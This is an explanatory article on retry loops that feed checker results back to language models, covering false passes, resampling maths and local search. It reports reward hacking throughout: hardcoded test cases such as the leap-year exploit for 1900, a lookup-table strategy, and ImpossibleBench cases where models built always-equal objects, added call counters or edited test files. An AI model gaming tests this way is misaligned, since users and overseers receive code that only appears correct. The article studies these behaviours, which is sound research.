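# Retrying with feedback: how language models search against the checker that grades them

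## What is a retry loop, and what can it tell the model after a failure?

A retry loop is a program that gives a task to a language model (a system that generates text or code from a text prompt), runs an automatic check on the output, and calls the model again if the output fails. Most people encounter retry loops in coding tools, where the model writes a function, a test suite runs, and the model tries again if a test fails. Researchers also use retry loops to speed up programs for graphics chips, write control code for robots, and look for proofs.

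The practice is now routine. Anthropic, in its *best practices* for the coding agent Claude Code, advises users to give the model a check it can run, so that it reads the result and iterates until the check passes. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a command that automates this loop. The user types a completion condition, a small, fast model checks after every turn whether the condition holds, and another turn starts if it does not.

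After a failure, some retry loops start again from the original request. Others show the model its failed attempt with an error message, a failed test or a grade. This feedback describes the check, which is only a stand-in for what the user wants, so adding it may not be an improvement.

### The parts of a loop

The *specification* is what the user wants. It may be a precise statement, but more often it is a paragraph of English plus unwritten assumptions. The *checker* is whatever accepts, rejects or scores an output. It may be a set of unit tests (short programs that run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with an expected one), a scoring program, a proof checker, or a second language model used as a grader.

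Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, call this class "evaluators". They use "verifier" for those with a guarantee of soundness and "judge" for those without. Even a sound checker measures only part of the specification. A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but whoever wrote that statement may not have captured what was intended.

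The *stopping rule* ends the loop, usually at the first acceptance or after a fixed number of attempts. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends an explicit cap such as "stop after 5 tries". The remaining part of the loop is the information it carries from one attempt to the next. The model's weights do not change while the loop runs, so a failure can influence the next attempt only through the prompt.

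### Two loops that differ in one line

In *independent resampling*, every retry starts from the original prompt, with no trace of earlier attempts or verdicts:

```
prompt = task
repeat up to N times:
    output  = model(prompt)
    verdict = checker(output)
    if verdict is "accept": return output
```

A *feedback-conditioned retry* has a prompt that contains the failed attempt and something the checker said about it:

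```
prompt = task
repeat up to N times:
    output  = model(prompt)
    verdict = checker(output)
    if verdict is "accept": return output
    prompt  = task + output + reply(verdict)
```

Only the last line is new. If $x$ is the task, $y_t$ is attempt $t$ and $f_t$ is the reply to it, the first loop draws $y_{t+1}$ from $M(x)$ and the second draws it from $M(x, y_t, f_t)$. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a test environment for coding models, uses the second form for the next attempt. Some designs show the model its latest attempt, and others show its best so far.

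The first loop needs some randomness to work. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that when the model always picked its most probable next word, every retry returned a byte-identical program. Verma therefore ran the retries at a temperature of 0.8, which lets the model sometimes pick less probable words.

### A running example

Suppose the task is to write `is_leap(year)`, and the specification is the Gregorian rule that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. The checker is a suite of three tests.

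```python
assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(1900) == False
```

The model's first attempt is `return year % 4 == 0`, where `%` gives the remainder after division. It passes the first two tests and fails the third. Here are three possible second attempts.

```python
# A: correct
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

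# B: ordinary false pass
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0

# C: checker-specific exploit
def is_leap(year):
    if year == 1900:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

All three pass, but B and C are *false passes*, meaning the checker accepts them although they break the specification. B has a bug that a human programmer could easily have written and that the tests happen to miss. It leaves out the rule about 400, so it gets the year 2000 and every other multiple of 400 wrong.

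C is a *checker-specific exploit*, a false pass that depends on a peculiarity of this checker. It gives the same answer as the failed first attempt for every year except 1900, the one in the test. If the test used 1800 instead, B would still pass but C would fail. The definition depends on whether the program relies on the particular test, regardless of intent.

Real exploits can be more inventive. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, which makes every pass a false pass. In one illustration, a test requires that 7 not be prime, and the program contains the line `if x == 7: return False`. In other examples, GPT-5 built an object that compares as equal to any string, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter so that the second call would return a different result from the first. Some models edited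 the test file. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of these tasks.

Catching a false pass requires a *held-out test*, whose content and results never reach the model during the loop. The test must also cover an input on which the program fails. A held-out test for 2000 catches B but misses C, while one for 2100 does the reverse. The content has to stay hidden as well as the results. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) held back one configuration of each task for a final measurement, but three of the task descriptions mistakenly named it, and some models then wrote special branches for it.

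### What the loop can reply

The replies below run roughly from least to most revealing. The middle column applies each to the failed first attempt at `is_leap`.

| Reply | Example | What it discloses about the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The task again | Nothing |
| Bare failure notice | "Your solution failed." | This attempt fails somewhere |
| Score | "2 of 3 tests passed." | The number of tests, and how many this attempt fails |
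| One failed input | "`is_leap(1900)`: expected False, got True." | One test, complete |
| Full error trace | The same, with file, line number and the failing assertion | That test and where it sits, perhaps its neighbours |
| Written criticism | "Century years are leap years only if 400 divides them." | Whatever the grader knew and chose to mention |

Researchers use the second row, the *content-free notice*, as a placebo. It says only that the attempt failed, so comparing its results with those of an informative reply shows whether the information had any effect. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a code-repair benchmark, used "The code is wrong. Please fix it." as its notice.

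A score can be designed to give the model little information. In one repair experiment in *CausalVerify* (2026), which tests models on statistical analyses, the feedback gave the number of runs in which the estimate fell outside the accepted range, but not the size or sign of the error or the correct answer.

Many working loops use several rows, depending on how the attempt failed. In *GPU Forecasters* (2026), the retry prompt for graphics-chip code contains the previous program and one of four replies: a compiler error, an exception with its traceback, a notice of incorrect output, or a speed score with the slowest cases listed first.

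A compiler error can be long and detailed yet contain no information about the tests, because the tests never ran. A trace therefore belongs near the bottom of the table only when it comes from a failed test. Exploit C needs the number 1900, which neither a notice nor a single score contains. If the tests are already in the task prompt, as they were for the simpler tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, the model has that number before its first attempt and the reply adds less.

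Feedback that reveals more is not necessarily more useful, either. Dai and colleagues had a language model write criticism with and without seeing the correct solution. Across five tested models, criticism written with the solution led to a successful repair 62.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% for test output. Criticism written without the solution led to a repair only 48.8% of the time, less than the 53.1% for the fixed placebo message. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) reports an even smaller difference for Java. On programs with compiler errors, the compiler's own message led to 47 repairs out of 50, and a simple notice led to 46.

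### Two things that vary separately

In a feedback-conditioned retry, the model sees its old attempt and learns something about the checker, though either can happen without the other.

| | No test content | Failed inputs shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Old attempt absent** | The task alone | The task and the failed inputs |
| **Old attempt present** | The task, the old code and a failure notice | The task, the old code and the failed inputs |

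In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) ran all four combinations on small code models, with the same number of attempts for each. A fifth condition kept the old code but replaced the failed inputs with an equal number of generic bullet points, such as "the result is deterministic for the same inputs". This was to check whether any gain from the failed inputs came merely from having a list of requirements in the prompt. A program counted as a success only if it also passed a second set of tests that no prompt contained.

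Verma's design tests parts of the same packet separately. One condition adds nothing to the original prompt, the next adds the failed program with a content-free notice, and a third replaces the notice with a diagnosis, which gives the failing input and its expected and observed values. Comparing the first two conditions measures the effect of having the model reread its failed program, and comparing the second and third measures the effect of the diagnosis. A last condition also asks the model to explain the failure in prose before it rewrites the program. No condition gives the diagnosis without the failed program, so the design cannot show the effect of the diagnosis alone.

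Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, tested that combination on programs for a simulated robot arm. They allowed five retries for each of 252 failed programs. Plain resampling recovered 68.3% of them. Short instructions chosen according to the type of failure, with the old program left out, recovered 85.3%. When the prompt also contained the old program and asked for an edit, recovery fell to 21.4%. The wording of the request changed too, so the old program may not explain the whole drop. Still, comparing only the edit condition with resampling would have made feedback look harmful.

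The old attempt also affects how much the next one differs from it. C is the first attempt with two lines added. *Local search* changes a current candidate a little at a time, guided by how each change scores. A loop that shows the model its old program and a verdict at least makes this possible, while a loop that discards the old program has no current candidate to change.

### Stopping at a pass, or keeping the best score

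Both loops above are *threshold loops*, which stop at the first output the checker accepts. Anthropic's example of a typical goal is to migrate a module to a new interface until every place that uses it compiles and the tests pass. A loop that scores outputs numerically is also a threshold loop if it stops once a score passes a fixed threshold.

A *score-keeping loop* keeps the best-scoring output so far and goes on trying to beat it. Gallego's version, which searches for faster graphics-chip programs, comes down to this:

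```
best  = starting program
reply = none
repeat K times:
    output = model(task + best + reply)
    reply  = measurements(output)
    if score(output) > score(best): best = output
return best
```

The new program must score strictly higher to replace the old one. The held-out configuration is measured only once, after the search ends, and the result never enters a prompt. A smaller variant in *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) runs for at most three turns, feeds back a condensed report of errors and timings, and submits the best turn, ranking correctness ahead of speed.

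A loop can use a threshold or keep score whether it resamples or gives feedback. For example, it can draw fifty fresh programs and keep the fastest. A flawed checker affects the two stopping rules differently. In a threshold loop, the first false pass ends the search, so no later attempt can make the result worse. In a score-keeping loop, even a correct program can score higher by fitting the measured cases more closely, for instance with a fast branch for the one setting that the benchmark times.

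### The question

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Researchers have mostly studied it in training, where the score changes the model's weights. *In-context reward hacking* happens during use, when the contents of the prompt lead a model to drift toward whatever a flawed score rewards, with no change to its weights. A feedback-conditioned loop is an obvious place to look for it.

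The message about 1900 can help a model reach A, B or C, so feedback may change what kind of output passes as well as how soon one passes. The *false-pass share*, the fraction of accepted outputs that are false passes, helps show whether it does. In an invented example, a resampling loop and a feedback loop each run on 100 tasks. Both have the same cap on attempts, because extra attempts alone give correct programs and false passes more chances to appear. Resampling gets 60 outputs accepted, of which 6 are false passes, a share of 10%. Feedback gets 90 accepted, of which 27 are false passes, a share of 30%. The feedback loop produces more correct programs, 63 against 54, but its user has more reason to distrust each program it accepts. A researcher who counted only acceptances would see the increase from 60 to 90 and miss the higher false-pass share.

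## What does independent resampling return?

In independent resampling, the checker only filters the model's outputs. Every attempt uses the same prompt, so each possible output is as likely on the fiftieth draw as on the first. This makes the loop simple enough to analyze exactly, and the result is a baseline for any loop that adds feedback.

### A single task

Take one task, and let $c$ be the chance that a draw gives a correct output that the checker accepts. Let $e$ be the chance that it gives a false pass. The checker rejects everything else, with probability $1-c-e$. For the loop to return a false pass on draw $k$, the first $k-1$ draws must all fail and the next must be a false pass, which has probability $(1-c-e)^{k-1}e$. Summing over a cap of $N$ draws gives

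$$P(\text{returns a false pass}) = \frac{e}{c+e}\left[1-(1-c-e)^N\right].$$

The formula for a correct output is the same, but with $c$ in the numerator. The bracketed term is the probability that the loop accepts an output. Dividing by it gives the share of accepted outputs that are false passes, $e/(c+e)$, which does not depend on $N$.

With $c=0.09$ and $e=0.01$, one accepted output in ten is a false pass, whatever the cap on draws. Raising the cap from one draw to fifty increases the chance of returning a false pass from 1% to about 10% and the chance of returning a correct output from 9% to about 90%, because the loop then almost certainly returns something.

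*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a theoretical paper on imperfect checkers, separates the model's contribution to these numbers from the checker's. If the model is correct with probability $p$, and the checker accepts a correct output with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, then $c=\tau p$ and $e=f(1-p)$. The false-pass share therefore depends on the model as well as the checker. If a checker accepts every correct output and 5% of wrong ones, the share is 1.2% for a model that is right on 80% of draws and 17% for one that is right on 20%.

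If the checker also rejects half of the second model's correct outputs, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 17% to 29%. If the checker never accepted a wrong output, rejecting correct ones would only increase the number of draws needed.

The paper also shows that with a small budget, the imperfect checker does almost as well as a perfect one. In the example with $c=0.09$, five draws return a correct output 36.9% of the time, compared with 37.6% if the checker rejected every wrong output. After fifty draws, the figures are 89.5% and 99.1%. A short trial that counts only correct results therefore reveals little about the ceiling.

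### How far the loop can move from the model's usual output

The constant share follows from a more general result. Write $M(y)$ for the chance that the model produces output $y$ on one draw. Given that the loop returns something, the chance that it returns a particular accepted output is

$$Q(y)=\frac{M(y)}{c+e}.$$

Independent resampling returns a sample from the model's original distribution, conditioned on passing. Every accepted output becomes more likely by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change. In the leap-year example, if the model writes B (which forgets the rule about 400) fifty times as often as C (which recognises the year 1900), B also turns up fifty times as often as C among the accepted programs, however many draws are made.

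The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(Q/M)$ over outputs drawn from $Q$. Here the ratio is always $1/(c+e)$, so the divergence is

$$D(Q\,\|\,M)=\ln\frac{1}{c+e}.$$

For $c+e=0.1$ that is about 2.3, which again depends on how rarely outputs pass and not on the number of draws. Suppose the model writes a certain exploit once in a million draws. On this task, where one draw in ten passes, the exploit makes up one accepted output in 100,000. On a task where only one draw in 100,000 passes, it makes up one accepted output in ten. If no correct output can pass, as with the contradictory tests of *ImpossibleBench*, then $c=0$ and every accepted output is an exploit.

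These results do not apply to a retry that includes the failed attempt, because the new prompt has its own $c$ and $e$.

### Why the share still rises across a set of tasks

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the fraction of problems that a model solves at least once in a given number of independent attempts, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues that a model must fix in an existing codebase, coverage for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Each SWE-bench Lite attempt was a whole session with software tools, so the model could react to results within an attempt, but it had no information from other attempts.

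Success meant passing the unit tests, so the 56% includes any incorrect solutions that passed. In 11.3% of the problems, the tests also gave different results on the same code. Two issues involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so programs that did not sort them passed on some runs and failed on others.

Easy problems pass early, so late gains in coverage come from hard ones. This changes the mix of tasks behind the accepted outputs. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are like A, with $c=0.5$ and $e=0.005$, and half are like B, with $c=0.01$ and $e=0.01$.

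| Cap on draws | A accepted | B accepted | Pooled false-pass share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 33.2% | 13.2% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 86.7% | 23.8% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 25.5% |

The share of passes that are false stays constant on each task, at about 1% on A tasks and 50% on B tasks. The pooled share still rises almost ninefold with more draws, without any feedback, because B tasks take longer to produce a pass. An output that first passes on the tenth draw is a false pass 47% of the time, since a task that hasn't passed in nine draws is almost certainly a B task.

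The rise depends on hard tasks having the larger share of false passes. If most false passes came from tasks that are easy to pass, for example because their tests accept nearly any answer, extra draws would lower the pooled share.

Any study of feedback must remove this effect, and giving both loops the same cap is not enough. Suppose a feedback loop with a cap of five gets an output accepted on every task, without changing the share on A or on B. Its pooled share is 25.5%, compared with 5.4% for resampling with the same cap. Feedback would appear to have made the outputs much less trustworthy, when it had only gotten outputs accepted on more of the B tasks. The invented comparison in the previous section, with shares of 10% and 30%, could arise the same way.

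The remedy is to compare within tasks. With enough independent draws, a researcher can estimate $c$ and $e$ for each task, then average $e/(c+e)$ over the tasks that the feedback loop completed. That average is the share resampling would have reached if it had continued until each of those tasks passed. A higher share under feedback would show that feedback changed what kind of output passes. Very hard tasks require many draws, because $e/(c+e)$ can't be estimated without some passes.

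### The effect in short Python exercises

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured false passes under resampling with models that are now old. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, with the few unit tests for each exercise as the checker. The held-out test was HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same exercises. They treated a program that passed all the tests as correct. They drew at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP.

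One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote this:

```python
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The program turns 2.5 into 2, but the original tests contained only integers, so it passed. The paper's other examples of false passes come from mistakes in logic, missed edge cases, and code too slow for large inputs. These are all ordinary bugs, like the one in leap-year program B.

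Weaker models had a higher share of false passes among their accepted programs, and this share fell almost linearly as single-draw accuracy rose. For many of them, even an unlimited number of draws could not match one draw from GPT-4o. The authors suspect that weaker models understand the exercises less well. They may be right, but the formula $e=f(1-p)$ predicts more false passes from weaker models even if every model's wrong programs are equally likely to pass the tests.

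They then added a penalty for false passes. A correct program earned 1, a false pass lost between 0 and 8, and a loop that found nothing scored 0. They shuffled the 200 programs for each exercise 1,000 times and computed the average reward for every cap on the number of draws. When the penalty was 4, the best cap was five draws or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though extra draws were not penalized. When the penalty was high enough, the best cap was zero draws.

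On a single task with known $c$ and $e$, no such turning point exists. If a false pass costs $\lambda$, the expected reward after $N$ draws is

$$\frac{c-\lambda e}{c+e}\left[1-(1-c-e)^N\right],$$

so either every further draw helps or the loop should never start. The small finite optimum comes from the mix of tasks, and an appendix by Stroebl and colleagues shows how. Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B describe 58% of the exercises as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per draw, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

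The first draw has a 56% chance of producing a correct pass and an 11% chance of producing a false one. One rejection raises the probability that the exercise is hard from 42% to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%. On the third draw, a false pass (21%) is more likely than a correct one (15%). If a false pass does as much harm as a correct pass does good, the user should stop after two draws.

The false-pass rate rose steeply with the number of draws for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for Code Llama, and the authors could not explain the difference.

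Some further support comes from mathematics, where a checker that compares only the final answer accepts a right answer with invalid reasoning. This is a false pass if the user wanted a valid solution. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that extra sampling did not eliminate such solutions, and that they were more common on harder benchmarks. They can be rare on easy problems. Brown and colleagues read 105 accepted solutions to grade-school word problems and found sound reasoning in over 90%. Three of the exceptions came from a problem whose answer key was wrong.

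### False passes in current test suites

HumanEval exercises are a few lines long, but more recent audits cover changes to real software. The best-studied benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues that human reviewers screened. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) with which the 30 leading systems had passed the benchmark's tests. Their stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these patches (19.8%), and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

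One of the issues requires changing how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The receiving function accepts only text, so the code must convert the password first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The authors read 100 of the rejected patches and found that 47 had errors in logic and 35 were incomplete fixes.

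Another check on the same benchmark gives a lower figure. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in their review, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, that running all the developers' available tests on 877 passing patches showed that 68 (7.8%) were wrong. Comparing the patches with the reference fix on generated inputs flagged 260. People then examined 77 of the flagged patches and found that 22 were wrong and 4 were right. The other 51 remained uncertain, which usually means the issue does not specify what the program should do. So part of the spread between estimates comes from unclear specifications rather than from the tests.

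A loop often has to rely on tests that a language model wrote, because people haven't yet written any for the new issue. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment with such tests on 449 tasks. Of the first patches that passed them, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the withheld tests.

To assess the selection effect, we also need to know whether the share of false passes is larger on hard tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, using SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks for training models. They drew eight attempts per task from a model with 9 billion parameters and obtained 1,854 distinct passing patches. They counted a patch as a false pass only if two language models labelled it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. They found that 26.1% of the patches were false passes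 and another 37.3% were undetermined. Two of the authors checked 15 of the false passes without seeing the labels. One judged 10 of them wrong and the other 12, so some labels are mistaken. On the other hand, the rule misses fixes that are merely incomplete.

Across tasks with one to eight passes in eight attempts, the share ranged from 19% to 36%. A shift from the lowest to the highest value would not quite double the pooled share, which is far less than in the example of A and B. But the number of passes includes false ones, so a task with many false passes looks easy. The figures also exclude tasks with no pass in eight attempts, which are the tasks a longer loop would use its draws on.

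Before measuring this, Zhang and colleagues removed or repaired tasks whose tests reject correct fixes. In a sample of the original collection, 74% of the tasks that the model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Such tests lower $c$ but may not lower $e$ as much, so the share on the hardest tasks of an unrepaired benchmark may well be higher than 36%.

Harder benchmarks do not necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for part of SWE-Bench Pro, a more difficult successor, and scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken. Tests that let incomplete fixes through were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to human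 reviewers, and in 4.1% according to an automated review. Most of the broken tasks had other faults, such as tests that were too strict.

Better tests take a lot of work, and they can reject correct fixes. The new tests in *SWE-ABS* at first required details of the reference fix in 53 of the 500 tasks and had to be corrected. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned set of 642 tasks, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults.

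Many users want more from a patch than passing even a good test suite. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers judge more than correctness, so this figure does not measure the share of false passes, as the other audits do.

Changing what the loop draws from can also make results worse. Before language models, repair programs such as SPR and Prophet tried candidate edits one after another until the tests passed. Long and Rinard, whose work Wu and colleagues review, found that wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When they gave the programs a larger range of edits to try, accepting an early passing patch led to fewer correct repairs, because the extra edits added more to $e$ than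 to $c$.

### Sound checkers

A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that breaks the property it checks. A handful of unit tests cannot be sound for a program that must work on every input, and a language model grader is not guaranteed to be sound either. Proof checkers such as Lean do provide this guarantee. Lean is a language for writing computer-verifiable proofs, and it accepts a proof only if each step follows from its rules. Relative to the formal statement, $e$ and the false-pass share are therefore both zero, for any number of draws and any mix of tasks. Brown and colleagues used Lean to check up to 10,000 attempts at each of 130 competition problems, so more attempts could only help.

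The code around a sound checker can undo this. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build engineering software, including a tool that turns a hardware description into a circuit. A solver then tried to prove that each circuit matched its description. But the grading rule required success on only 90% of the cases, so 12 of 13 designs earned full marks, and a circuit with a proven counterexample passed.

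A proof checker also cannot detect a badly stated theorem. Suppose a user wants a proof that $2^n \ge n^2$ for every whole number $n \ge 4$, and writes it in Lean as $2^n - n^2 \ge 0$, with natural numbers throughout. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so $8-9$ equals 0 and the statement holds for every $n$, including $n=3$, where the intended inequality is false. Lean correctly accepts a one-line proof of this statement, but that proof establishes nothing about the growth of $2^n$. Since the loop returns passing proofs in proportion to how often the model writes them, it will probably return that one. Further draws cannot expose the mistake, so someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

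## When does feedback turn retries into a local search?

Retrying with feedback changes the prompt after every failure, so the chance of a correct pass, $c$, and the chance of a false pass, $e$, can change from one attempt to the next. Local search is a simple model of how they could grow.

### What a local search needs

A local search needs a current candidate, small changes to it, and a signal that distinguishes better candidates from worse ones. The simplest version is hill climbing, which changes the candidate slightly, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats.

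A classic use is satisfiability, the problem of setting true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list holds. A clause such as "$x$ is true or $y$ is false" holds if at least one of its conditions is met. Schöning (2002), in *A Probabilistic Algorithm for k-SAT Based on Limited Local Search and Restart*, analyzed a method that starts from a random setting, then repeatedly picks a clause that fails and flips a random variable in it. If it has not found a solution after $3n$ flips, where $n$ is the number of variables, it starts again. Papadimitriou had already shown that for clauses with two conditions, such flips find a solution, if there is one, in a number of steps that grows as $n^2$. With 100 variables, that is on the order of 10,000 flips, compared with about $10^{30}$ possible settings.

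A failing clause is like a failed test in a retry prompt. It shows where the candidate is wrong, but not how to put it right. Retry loops differ in how much of this they supply:

| Loop | Current candidate | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Independent resampling | None | None |
| Retry with the failed inputs but not the old program | None | Some failed inputs |
| Retry with the old program and a content-free notice | Latest attempt | It failed |
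| Retry with the old program and a failed test | Latest attempt | Where it failed |
| Score-keeping loop with feedback | Best attempt so far | Whether the last change raised the score, often with details |

None of these loops guarantees small changes. That depends on the model, which can edit two lines or rewrite the whole program.

A retry without the old program can still benefit from the message, as in Aphale and Singh's robot-arm experiment, but the loop is then resampling from a better prompt rather than doing a local search. If the loop shows the model its latest attempt instead of its best one, a bad edit becomes the new starting point. The score-keeping loop for graphics-chip programs, which Gallego calls a "vanilla hill-climber", avoids this problem.

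### Ten tests

Suppose a checker has ten tests, and each new program passes each test independently with probability 1/2. A program passes all ten with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so independent resampling takes 1,024 attempts on average. A typical program passes five tests, but resampling starts over without using that partial progress.

Now suppose the loop reports one failure at a time, and each retry has a 1/2 chance of repairing the reported failure and breaks nothing. The first attempt fails five tests on average and each repair takes two retries on average, so the expected total is $1+5\times 2=11$ attempts. Within 20 attempts, this loop passes 97% of the time, compared with 2% for resampling.

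A reply that gives only the number of tests passed is less useful, because the model doesn't know which test to work on. Suppose each retry works on one of the ten tests at random, again with a 1/2 chance of fixing it if it is failing, and the loop keeps the result only if the score rises. With $k$ tests still failing, a retry has a $k/20$ chance of success. The last repair takes 20 retries on average, and the whole search takes about 46 attempts.

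A bare pass or fail doesn't show which failed attempts are closer to correct. Theorists call this case a needle in a haystack, because every candidate except one has the same score. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) points out that no algorithm can beat exhaustive search on it. In the ten-test example, a search that never repeated a failed combination would still need about 512 attempts on average. The opposite extreme is a score that counts the correct parts of a solution. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) describes this as the easiest function with a single best point for a simple search that keeps the better candidate at each step.

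Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, proved a more general result. Their learner must find a hidden solution with $L$ steps and $m$ options per step. They measure difficulty by the "transfer eluder dimension", roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which the feedback on earlier attempts leaves each new attempt's result uncertain. Up to a constant factor, the difficulty is as follows.

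| Feedback | Difficulty | For 10 steps with 2 options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is correct | $m^L$ | 1,024 |
| The position of the first wrong step | $mL$ | 20 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 10 |
| The whole solution | 1 | 1 |

The proof assumes that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average it fits the true solution at least as well as any other. Feedback from a flawed checker reflects what that checker accepts, so it can lead the learner to a wrong answer that passes just as quickly as to a correct one.

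The ten-test example also makes resampling look worse than it usually is. Real tests are rarely independent, since a program that handles the task properly passes all of them. If the ten tests always passed or failed as a group, and each draw had a 1/2 chance of passing, resampling would need two draws on average and feedback could save almost nothing. Feedback gives a large speed-up only when the model can get parts of the task right separately.

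### Ten tests and a lookup table

Suppose instead that the model ignores the task. Each failure reveals one hidden input and its expected output, and the model adds that pair to a lookup table. After ten failures the table contains all ten tests, so the model passes by the eleventh attempt at the latest. Without feedback, even a model that knew all ten inputs would guess every output correctly only once in $10^{30}$ attempts on average, if each output was one of 1,000 equally likely numbers.

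The lookup table takes about as many attempts as the honest repairs did but requires no ability at the task. A model whose honest repairs never worked would still pass on the eleventh attempt with the table. A faster, mixed strategy is to keep the first program and add a special case for each reported failure, as exploit C does for the year 1900. The first program fails five tests on average, so this takes about six attempts, compared with eleven for honest repairs that work half the time.

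If the tests are in the task prompt from the start, the model can write the table on its first attempt, so feedback adds little to this route, though it may still help with honest repairs, for example by showing what the program returned. An experiment with visible tests therefore can't show how much feedback would help an exploit when the tests are hidden. Limits on what the checker reveals also matter, because the model can't fill the table if the loop discloses only four of the ten tests.

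### When the chances change from attempt to attempt

Let $c_t$ be the chance that attempt $t$ is a correct pass, given that all earlier attempts failed, and let $e_t$ be the chance that it is a false pass. The chance that the loop is still running after $t$ attempts is

$$S_t=S_{t-1}(1-c_t-e_t),\qquad S_0=1.$$

After at most $N$ attempts, the false-pass share is

$$\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{N}S_{t-1}e_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{N}S_{t-1}(c_t+e_t)}.$$

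If $c$ and $e$ stay constant, this reduces to $e/(c+e)$, the same as for independent resampling. The next table starts from $c=0.09$ and $e=0.01$ and shows the effect of feedback that doubles one or both at each attempt. The last two rows stop at four attempts because a fifth would push $c$ above 1.

| What doubles | Attempts | Correct | False pass | False-pass share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 36.9% | 4.1% | 10% |
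| $e$ | 5 | 35.8% | 20.8% | 37% |
| $c$ | 4 | 84.5% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Both | 4 | 82.2% | 9.1% | 10% |

When only $e$ doubles, the loop accepts 57% of the time instead of 41%, but it returns slightly fewer correct programs because some of the false passes end runs that would have reached a correct program later. When both double, the share doesn't change, but the user receives more false passes because the loop accepts more outputs.

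The share of accepted outputs that are false passes is an average of $e_t/(c_t+e_t)$, weighted by how often the loop accepts an output at each attempt. Feedback therefore makes the share worse on a given task only if it increases the chance of a false pass relative to that of a correct one. The local-search model does not determine whether this happens.

### Guided and random search in older repair programs

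Researchers compared guided and unguided search against a test suite well before language models wrote patches. GenProg, a repair tool for C code, starts with a population of random patches that delete statements or copy them from elsewhere in the same program. It runs the tests on each patched version, favours patches that pass more tests, then mutates and combines those. Another tool, RSRepair, tries random single edits without building on earlier ones.

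*The Strength of Random Search on Automated Program Repair* (Qi, Mao and colleagues, 2014) compared GenProg with random search on 24 real bugs. Random search needed fewer trials on 23 of them. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) suggested a reason. For most bugs in the benchmark, the original program failed only one test, so a patch could raise the score only by passing every test. GenProg therefore had no partial improvements in score to guide its search on those bugs.

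Guided search does better when a repair has several parts. *ARJA* (2017) compares a Java repair program that builds on its better patches with a random version that doesn't. The guided version repaired more bugs, particularly bugs that needed changes in more than one place. On one bug, the random version was faster when it found a repair, but it found one in only 3 of 30 runs.

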